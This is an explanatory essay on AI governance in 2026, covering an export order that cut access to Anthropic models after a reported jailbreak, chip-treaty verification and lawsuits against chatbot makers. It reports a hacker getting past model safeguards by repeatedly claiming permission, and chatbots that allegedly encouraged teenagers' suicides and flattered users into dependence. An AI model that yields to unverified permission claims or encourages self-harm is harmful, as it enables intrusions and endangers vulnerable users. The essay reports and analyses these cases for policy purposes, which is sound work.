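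1. A company holds controlled "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, or it holds source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read.
2. Inside the United States, it releases that technology or code to a foreign person, roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.
3. The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency, so the company needs whatever licence it would need to send the item there.

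An Anthropic researcher from France who works directly with Fable 5's weights fits this description fairly well, but a French student in Ohio who asks Fable 5 to debug her homework does not. She gets an answer, but the weights stay on a server, and she never sees them or the source code.

The Commerce Department had long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took this position. Companies have relied on them ever since, and they were still on the department's website in June. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export law to remote use, so its members evidently thought existing law didn't cover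 it.

The department could reply that access to a model may leak some of what is in it. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. But the rules already allow a similar leak. They exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

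Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests treating the model's answers as the export instead. A reply that contains working attack code might count as information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. This theory comes much closer to the actual danger, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning particular outputs. Rozenshtein still found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A lawyer whom Herrera and Nolan interviewed said the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

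Even if using a model is an export, the department needed authority to demand a licence for it. Lutnick cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, which the department had reportedly never used. He also cited a rule on military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought Mythos's reported abilities gave some factual support for concern about such users, but they knew of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

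The administration may have chosen export controls for their speed. Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The administration could use this tool for stopping shipments to one buyer on a Friday afternoon, when it had no tool ready that was designed for a leaky safeguard.

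### Sorting users by nationality

The order and the complaint behind it give different answers to the six questions.

| Question | A controlled export | A faulty safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sensitive technology reaches foreigners | Users get past the model's safeguards |
| Responsible party | The exporter | The developer |
| Protected party | The nation, from hostile states | Anyone whose software a hacker might attack |
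| Measure | Users' nationality, licences | What a jailbreak lets someone do |
| Institution | The Commerce Department's export bureau | Government and outside testers |
| Tool | A licence | A better filter, monitoring, narrower access |

The order's terms allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 but barred a Canadian office worker. Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart, so both lost access. The order also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, including some the company might have needed to fix the flaw. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the shutdown, which was meant to stop attackers, ended up hurting the people who defend networks.

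One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order thrown out, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the lawsuit did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

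The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. It began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would take into account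 how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves to the attacker, and how easily people can find the technique.

The export order forced a company to negotiate over a safeguard, and the eventual remedy was the one a testing laboratory would have asked for from the start. Neither the safeguard nor the remedy had anything to do with nationality.

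The government still has leverage over AI companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and said no such review was necessary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward under the voluntary June scheme, Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

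### Whether the order was payback

Some people suspected that the jailbreak was a pretext. The Trump administration had been fighting Anthropic since the winter over how the military could use Claude, the company's main family of models.

The facts of that dispute are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it said Claude wasn't reliable enough, and on mass surveillance of Americans, where it said the law hadn't caught up with what AI could do.

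On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would brand it a danger to military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The first threat implied that the company endangered national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which no American business had received before, and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company.

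In August the California judge ruled that the government's action was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The ruling did not settle the dispute, because Anthropic was also fighting its label as a supply-chain risk in a federal appeals court. That court had declined in the spring to halt the label, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

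The case that the June order was payback rests partly on which companies it didn't restrict. If Anthropic's tests are right, its competitors' models could do what Fable 5 had done, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. An official told Axios that only models at the level of Mythos were a national security threat, but the reported jailbreak hadn't unlocked anything at that level. Hegseth also celebrated the export order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

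The sequence of events fits less well with the idea that the government wanted to hurt Anthropic. The warning came from one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and Jassy took it to the Treasury, not the Pentagon. Anthropic had told the government about Fable 5 several times before the release, and nobody objected, though objecting then would have been an easy way to hurt the company. The government lifted the controls in less than three weeks. On 26 June another developer said it was limiting the release of its new models to a small group at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

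Sacks denied any connection with the earlier fight, though he would presumably have done so even if there was one. The fight probably didn't cause the order, but it may well explain why officials with a doubtful report about a company they distrusted gave the company 90 minutes rather than a week.

### An agency in place of a letter

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project argues that even a sound technical case for the order would have needed a better process. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews every leading model for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute danger later, the agency would have 72 hours to check that specific claim against what it already knew about the model. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published a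 written finding within 30 days. Courts could review the result.

The remedies would depend on the danger:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would patch the model and monitor its use.
- If a model gave moderate help to people who misuse it, the agency could set conditions, narrow access and require more logging.
- A high-risk ability behind weak safeguards would bring temporary restrictions until the developer fixed them.
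- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon jailbreak belonged at the bottom of this list.

Critics usually object that the industry would capture such an agency, or that whoever holds power would politicise it. In October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Rasser replies that the June episode was the real case of capture, because the outcome depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". To protect the agency, he would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it from taxes rather than industry fees, and have several accredited evaluators compete.

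Rasser's claim that any capture risk would be strictly smaller than it is now goes too far. A permanent gate gives companies a reason to lobby over every release, and a large company can withstand a month's delay more easily than a start-up can. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser would build on, has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. An agency that small would depend on the companies it examines, and Anthropic has already offered to lend people and computers. But written findings would at least let outsiders see what the agency had decided and why, which nobody could do with Lutnick's letter.

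In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) doubts that either approach can keep dangerous models away from bad actors, because anyone can download a capable Chinese model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. He describes a hacker in Addis Ababa with modest skills who broke into at least 14 companies using two American models that were no longer the best available. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations, and the hacker got around those by saying more firmly that he had permission. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with a free model on his own computer. He thinks governments should put their effort into making networks harder to break into.

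That argument is strong for ordinary hacking but weaker for long, complicated attacks, where *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from the newsletter mtslive, ranks Mythos and one OpenAI model well above the rest. The British institute also estimates that open models trail by four to seven months, so a restriction can provide some time, which is useful if defenders spend it fixing their software. But the June order took Mythos 5 away from defenders too, and the first to regain access waited two weeks.

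## AI as a subject of arms control: treaties, chips and inspection

The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to models that Anthropic had already trained. Once a model is trained, a government has to control a file that is easy to copy. People who think of AI as a weapon usually want to intervene earlier, by controlling computer chips. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

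Proposals that compare AI to nuclear weapons borrow the tools of nuclear arms control. Advanced AI chips take the place of enriched uranium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Negotiators could cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Inspectors would visit data centres, and a new agency would do the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the IAEA keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and backs them up with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

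Chips suit arms control because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory.

Compute is a second-best measure of the danger a model poses. People fear what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so negotiators count training operations because they can. The available measure has probably shaped how people describe the danger as much as their descriptions have shaped the choice of measure.

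### Restraint and denial

People use nuclear vocabulary for two different policies, mutual restraint and denial. Mutual restraint is arms control in the usual sense. The 1991 START treaty, for example, required Washington and Moscow to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. Under denial, a country withholds the necessary materials and technology from a rival while continuing its own programme, as when Western governments jointly restricted sales of nuclear materials, munitions and semiconductors to the communist bloc during the cold war.

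| Question | Mutual restraint | Denying a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A race towards AI that nobody can control | A hostile state that gets advanced AI |
| Responsible party | Every government and company that trains frontier models | The rival, and exporters who supply it |
| Protected party | Everyone, rivals included | The nation |
| Measure | Operations per training run, chips accounted for | Chips sold abroad, lead over the rival |
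| Institution | A joint council with inspectors | The Commerce Department's export bureau |
| Tool | Caps on training, inspections | Licences |

"We should treat chips like uranium" could be a call for rival countries to stop AI development together, or for one country to win by denying chips to the others. So far the United States has adopted only the denial policy, and mutual restraint exists only in drafts.

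### A draft treaty

The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. It proposes a halt, possibly lasting decades, to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make such a system safe. They also argue that the roughly 10 per cent chance of human extinction that many experts give would be reason enough to stop.

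The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto. The rules for a new model depend on how many operations its training takes:

- Above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), governments would ban training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review beforehand. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would have to approve the run in writing.
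- Below 10²², anyone could train without asking.

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below what navies already had and made them scrap dozens of large ships.

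To enforce the caps, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

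Under the draft, members would also normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which gives those countries a reason to join.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to Taiwan signing an AI treaty as a state. Taiwan's nuclear inspections are a precedent for handling this problem, since Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

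Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. How persuasive this is depends mostly on how likely superintelligence seems, since someone who doubts that it is coming would see the surveillance but no danger that justifies it.

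The treaty's proponents concede that no government currently has the will to sign it, and they propose starting with smaller steps that build trust. Even if governments were willing, the approval rule would cause trouble, because an American inspector could block a harmless Chinese project for commercial reasons, or a Chinese inspector a harmless American one.

The draft lets people keep using existing models, based on a judgement in August 2025 that those models didn't obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research themselves. Models have improved a lot since then, so a treaty with the same rule would be riskier today. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police every computer that can run it. They can't simply order its deletion, because no country could prove to another that it had kept no copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which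 fits on a pocket-sized drive.

### Checking what chips are doing

Inspectors in a declared data centre would mainly need to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model. Scher and colleagues list several methods. The operator would declare what each group of chips is doing, and inspectors would rerun some of those jobs and compare the results. Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic would provide a second check. Since training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, inspectors could also require slow cables. If these methods didn't give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

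In principle, chips could automatically report how they are being used, which would make foreign inspectors unnecessary. But a chip's owner has physical access to it, and current security features wouldn't stop a capable state from tampering with it. Scher and colleagues think secure versions would take another two to five years to develop.

Neither party to a treaty will trust monitoring equipment that the other built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors could compare this record with the operator's declarations. Deciding which jobs to allow and finding undeclared chips are separate problems.

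Undeclared chips are a bigger worry than declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and sorted their measures by purpose: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. The proposals concentrate on monitoring known chips, perhaps partly because of the influence of the IAEA, whose routine work is checking what countries have declared. But a government that wanted to cheat would have little reason to do it where it was being monitored, unless it needed the computing power of the big declared sites.

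A government that wanted to cheat on a chip treaty could leave chips off its register, buy smuggled ones, or stockpile them before the treaty took effect. It could also put them in a military data centre and refuse to let inspectors in, citing secrecy. An honest government might refuse too, so a refusal wouldn't prove cheating, and Barnett worries that rivals could never be sure either way.

### How many chips it takes to reach 10²⁶ operations

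In January 2025 the US government set 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for controlling the export of model weights. Analysts can calculate how large a facility someone would need to reach it.

An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses an 8-bit format, which doubles the speed, and keeps the chips busy half the time. The two adjustments cancel out, so each chip does 9.89 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 1.17 million chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for 117 days.

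The table includes the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ for comparison. The figures do not account for the time that large clusters lose to faults and communication. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁴ | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 3 hours | A huge site that is very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 117 days | 28 hours | Cooling towers on a small building, 10 megawatts of power |
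| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 32 years | 117 days | A 12-metre container |
| 16 | 200 years | 2 years | Nothing distinctive |

Satellite monitoring works fairly well for enforcing the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, at least against a violator in a hurry. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts. It missed all four of the smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. About 3,200 chips would use that much power and could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. A violator willing to take that long might therefore go undetected, though rivals could move ahead in the meantime.

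The 10²⁴ limit is much harder to police from above. A hundred chips in a container could reach it in four months, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as that container would. Finding the container would take sales records, informers and local police, so the treaty would depend on each government's willingness to search its own territory. The main trade-off in setting a threshold is that a high one is easier to enforce but may let a dangerous model through. Four of the eight proposals name a limit for training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

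Sales records are fairly complete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest could be traced too, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. If those were as fast as an H100, 1 per cent of them would be enough for the 117-day run.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But their 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

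### Better algorithms and scattered chips

A fixed compute threshold gets weaker every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes between about 13 months and a little over four years. After such a fall, a training run that once needed 10,000 chips for 117 days would need only 100 of the same chips for the same time.

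Progress can also come in jumps, and those enforcing a treaty might have no warning of the next one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

The other way to evade a threshold is distributed training, which splits a job among many small sites. Seven sites with 16 chips each could together reach 10²⁴ operations in about 105 days if slow connections between them caused no delay. The draft treaty forbids this by counting chips that work together as one cluster, but someone would have to detect the coordination. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that competent cheaters might disguise it.

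Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Governments would ban or supervise work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds reviews of training data, for example by running software that detects AI-written text if the rules limit the use of such text.

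This part of the plan differs most from the nuclear model, because inspectors can't physically measure ideas. It also becomes less useful as AI systems take over research, because interviews with human staff would then miss much of the work. But without it, the chip limits would soon stop being effective. Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and most failures to track hardware as only difficult to reverse.

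### American chip controls

While researchers drafted treaties, the United States used export controls to deny China advanced AI chips, and it has both loosened and tightened those rules. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced AI chips to a company with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent, even if the chips are going to a third country, and officials had to remind exporters of this requirement in May 2026.

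In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited chip sales around the world and set the 10²⁶ threshold for exporting the weights of closed models, as the law firm King & Spalding explained. Most of the rule never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

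Eight months later the administration relaxed the rules for China itself. From 15 January 2026, officials began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough chips. The second condition makes sense for a country that wants to stay ahead, but it would be irrelevant to an arms controller, who would care about the total number of chips rather than who got them first.

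A Chinese company could still use restricted chips by renting time on them in, say, Malaysia, instead of importing them. The administration moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

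The new rule avoids the old question of whether remote use is an export, because it controls the chips in the data centre instead of the customer's use of them. Whether the chips need a licence also depends on who the customer is, regardless of what the customer does with them. If a Chinese retailer rents a lot of computing power to recommend shoes, the data centre's chips need a licence, but an American laboratory can train a model of any size without one.

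When the export bureau, BIS (2026), announced the rule, it said the United States was committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology". It called the hardware "super intelligence" chips, which is nearly the same word the treaty drafters in Berkeley use for something they want nobody to build.

Tools for enforcing export controls could later help to monitor a treaty, so policies of denial and restraint can share equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers ways to confirm that exported chips are where the buyer says they are. Auditors can direct a live video tour of a data centre. A newer method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.

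But export controls also work against a future treaty. They give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which already produces some notable AI chips. The more factories there are outside the current supply chain, the harder it will be for the treaty's monitors to track production.

### How much of the nuclear model fits

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a global scale. The idea of an "IAEA for AI" draws more criticism. Critics note that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, that software changes faster than institutions do, and that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. There has also been no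 AI disaster like Hiroshima to unite governments. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) adds that AI may spread too quickly for treaties to keep up.

Even the comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and they have many more harmless uses. Nuclear technology also has no equivalent to the public release of a model's weights.

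One reply to the critics is that verification was hard for nuclear weapons too. Hatz cites a 2023 study of nuclear arms control by Mauricio Baker, who argued that the problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that most uses of it don't require nuclear technology and AI to be much alike. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as deterrence, which some writers have adapted into a scheme where rivals hold back for fear that others will sabotage their AI projects. Its failures serve as warnings, and its boldest plans, such as the formal US proposal in 1946 that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities, make ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss.

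That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support a treaty that relies on counting chips. Such a treaty works only if chips resemble uranium in at least two ways: violators can't do without them, and inspectors can find them.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Vermeer notes that efforts to stop their spread focused on physical things, such as bomb material, tests and missiles. A similar system might suit AI if it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor.

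US attempts to restrict the spread of encryption software are a cautionary example for AI controls. They failed partly because people could share the software and partly because American law protects free speech. Vermeer advises against any policy that relies heavily on controlling software or model weights. Genetic engineering offers a more hopeful example. In the 1970s, scientists around the world observed a voluntary moratorium on some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. But those scientists were a small community that agreed on the risks, and there is no such agreement among AI researchers.

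These comparisons suggest that AI resembles nuclear technology until training ends and resembles encryption afterwards. The case for regulating chips is therefore strongest before anyone has trained the model.

The history of the 1946 proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, also bears on whether rivals would agree to act together. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a 2025 study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz discusses. They argue that the NPT became possible two decades later because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. American chip controls are meant to keep China from catching up, so if Boudreaux and colleagues are right about the NPT, more effective controls may delay a treaty longer.

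## Chatbots as defective products: lawsuits and liability laws

Under product liability law, a court decides whether a product's maker must pay for an injury that has already happened, whereas chip treaties are meant to prevent a disaster. Since 2024, American families have sued chatbot makers under this law, mostly after suicides.

A plaintiff generally has to show four things:

1. **A product.** The thing that did the harm is a product, as opposed to a service or an idea.
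2. **A defect.** Either the design was unsafe or the maker failed to warn users about a danger.
3. **Causation.** The defect led to the harm.
4. **Injury.** Somebody died or suffered another kind of harm that the law compensates.

Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts judge a design by whether it was as safe as an ordinary user would expect, or whether a safer one was available at a reasonable cost.

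The hardest part of a product liability claim against a chatbot company is showing that a chatbot is a product. American courts usually refuse to treat words and ideas as products. They refused in a case about Dungeons & Dragons books, and again when a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. A chatbot company can also argue that making it pay for a chatbot's words is censorship that violates the First Amendment. But a chatbot is also software that a company designs and sells. When a Lyft driver hit someone, a Florida court let the victim argue that the ride-hailing app was a defective product because it distracted drivers.

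### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or roles such as a therapist. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months. He quit his basketball team and wrote that he couldn't go a day without a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he killed himself, moments after he told the chatbot he could "come home" and it encouraged him to do so.

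Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida mostly refused in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win, so the ruling contains no finding about why Setzer died.

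Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. They had compared the chatbot's characters to those in video games, which are protected by the First Amendment, without explaining how the two were alike. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, which left the company free to raise the argument again.

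On the product question, she separated the app from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia could sue over the app's design, and she had complained about several features:

- The company didn't check users' ages.
- Users had no way to report problems or to exclude indecent content.
- The characters imitated human mannerisms, such as stuttering and pretending to type, and many insisted that they were real people.

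This distinction is hard to apply, because Setzer experienced the app's design mainly through the chatbot's words. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That is plausible for the lack of an age check, which might have kept him off the app, but less plausible for the lack of a button for reporting problems.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the founders had built the underlying model while working at Google, and that the app couldn't have run without Google's computers. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the company's conduct was directed at Setzer, not his mother.

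AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that the ruling on speech "misses the mark", and the free-speech group FIRE called the court's analysis cursory. The law professor Eric Goldman expected the decision to bring more suits. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers might eventually "extinguish the AI industry".

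The best-known ruling that a chatbot can be a product is one trial judge's preliminary decision, which no higher court reviewed. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

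### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself. They say OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also argue that ChatGPT was defective under the test of ordinary expectations because it wasn't as safe as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

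OpenAI disputes causation. In its answer that November, it said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Neither point settles the question, because a product can worsen an existing illness, and repeated warnings that have no effect may suggest that the conversation should have stopped. But a jury would have to decide what would have happened to Raine without ChatGPT, which no one can observe.

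In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in which plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for reinforcing delusions and encouraging suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Lawyers filed four more in October, including one for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

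Some of the victims never used the chatbot. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit proceed alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). OpenAI has asked another court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida lets bystanders sue under product liability, so plaintiffs don't need a customer relationship with the company. Foreseeability is harder to prove, because another person's decision comes between the chatbot and the death.

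### Eight attorneys general

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits with large identical passages. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by telling them its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to make users depend on it by flattering them and mimicking emotion, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a count over the testing of autonomous agents.

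No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which makes their task easier than the families'. A state can usually win by showing that a company misled consumers, without proving that the deception killed a particular person. It can also mostly avoid the argument over whether a chatbot's words are speech, because it is challenging the company's marketing, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

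| Question | A defective product (families) | A deceptive sale (states) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A design that draws in vulnerable users and handles crises badly | False assurances of safety |
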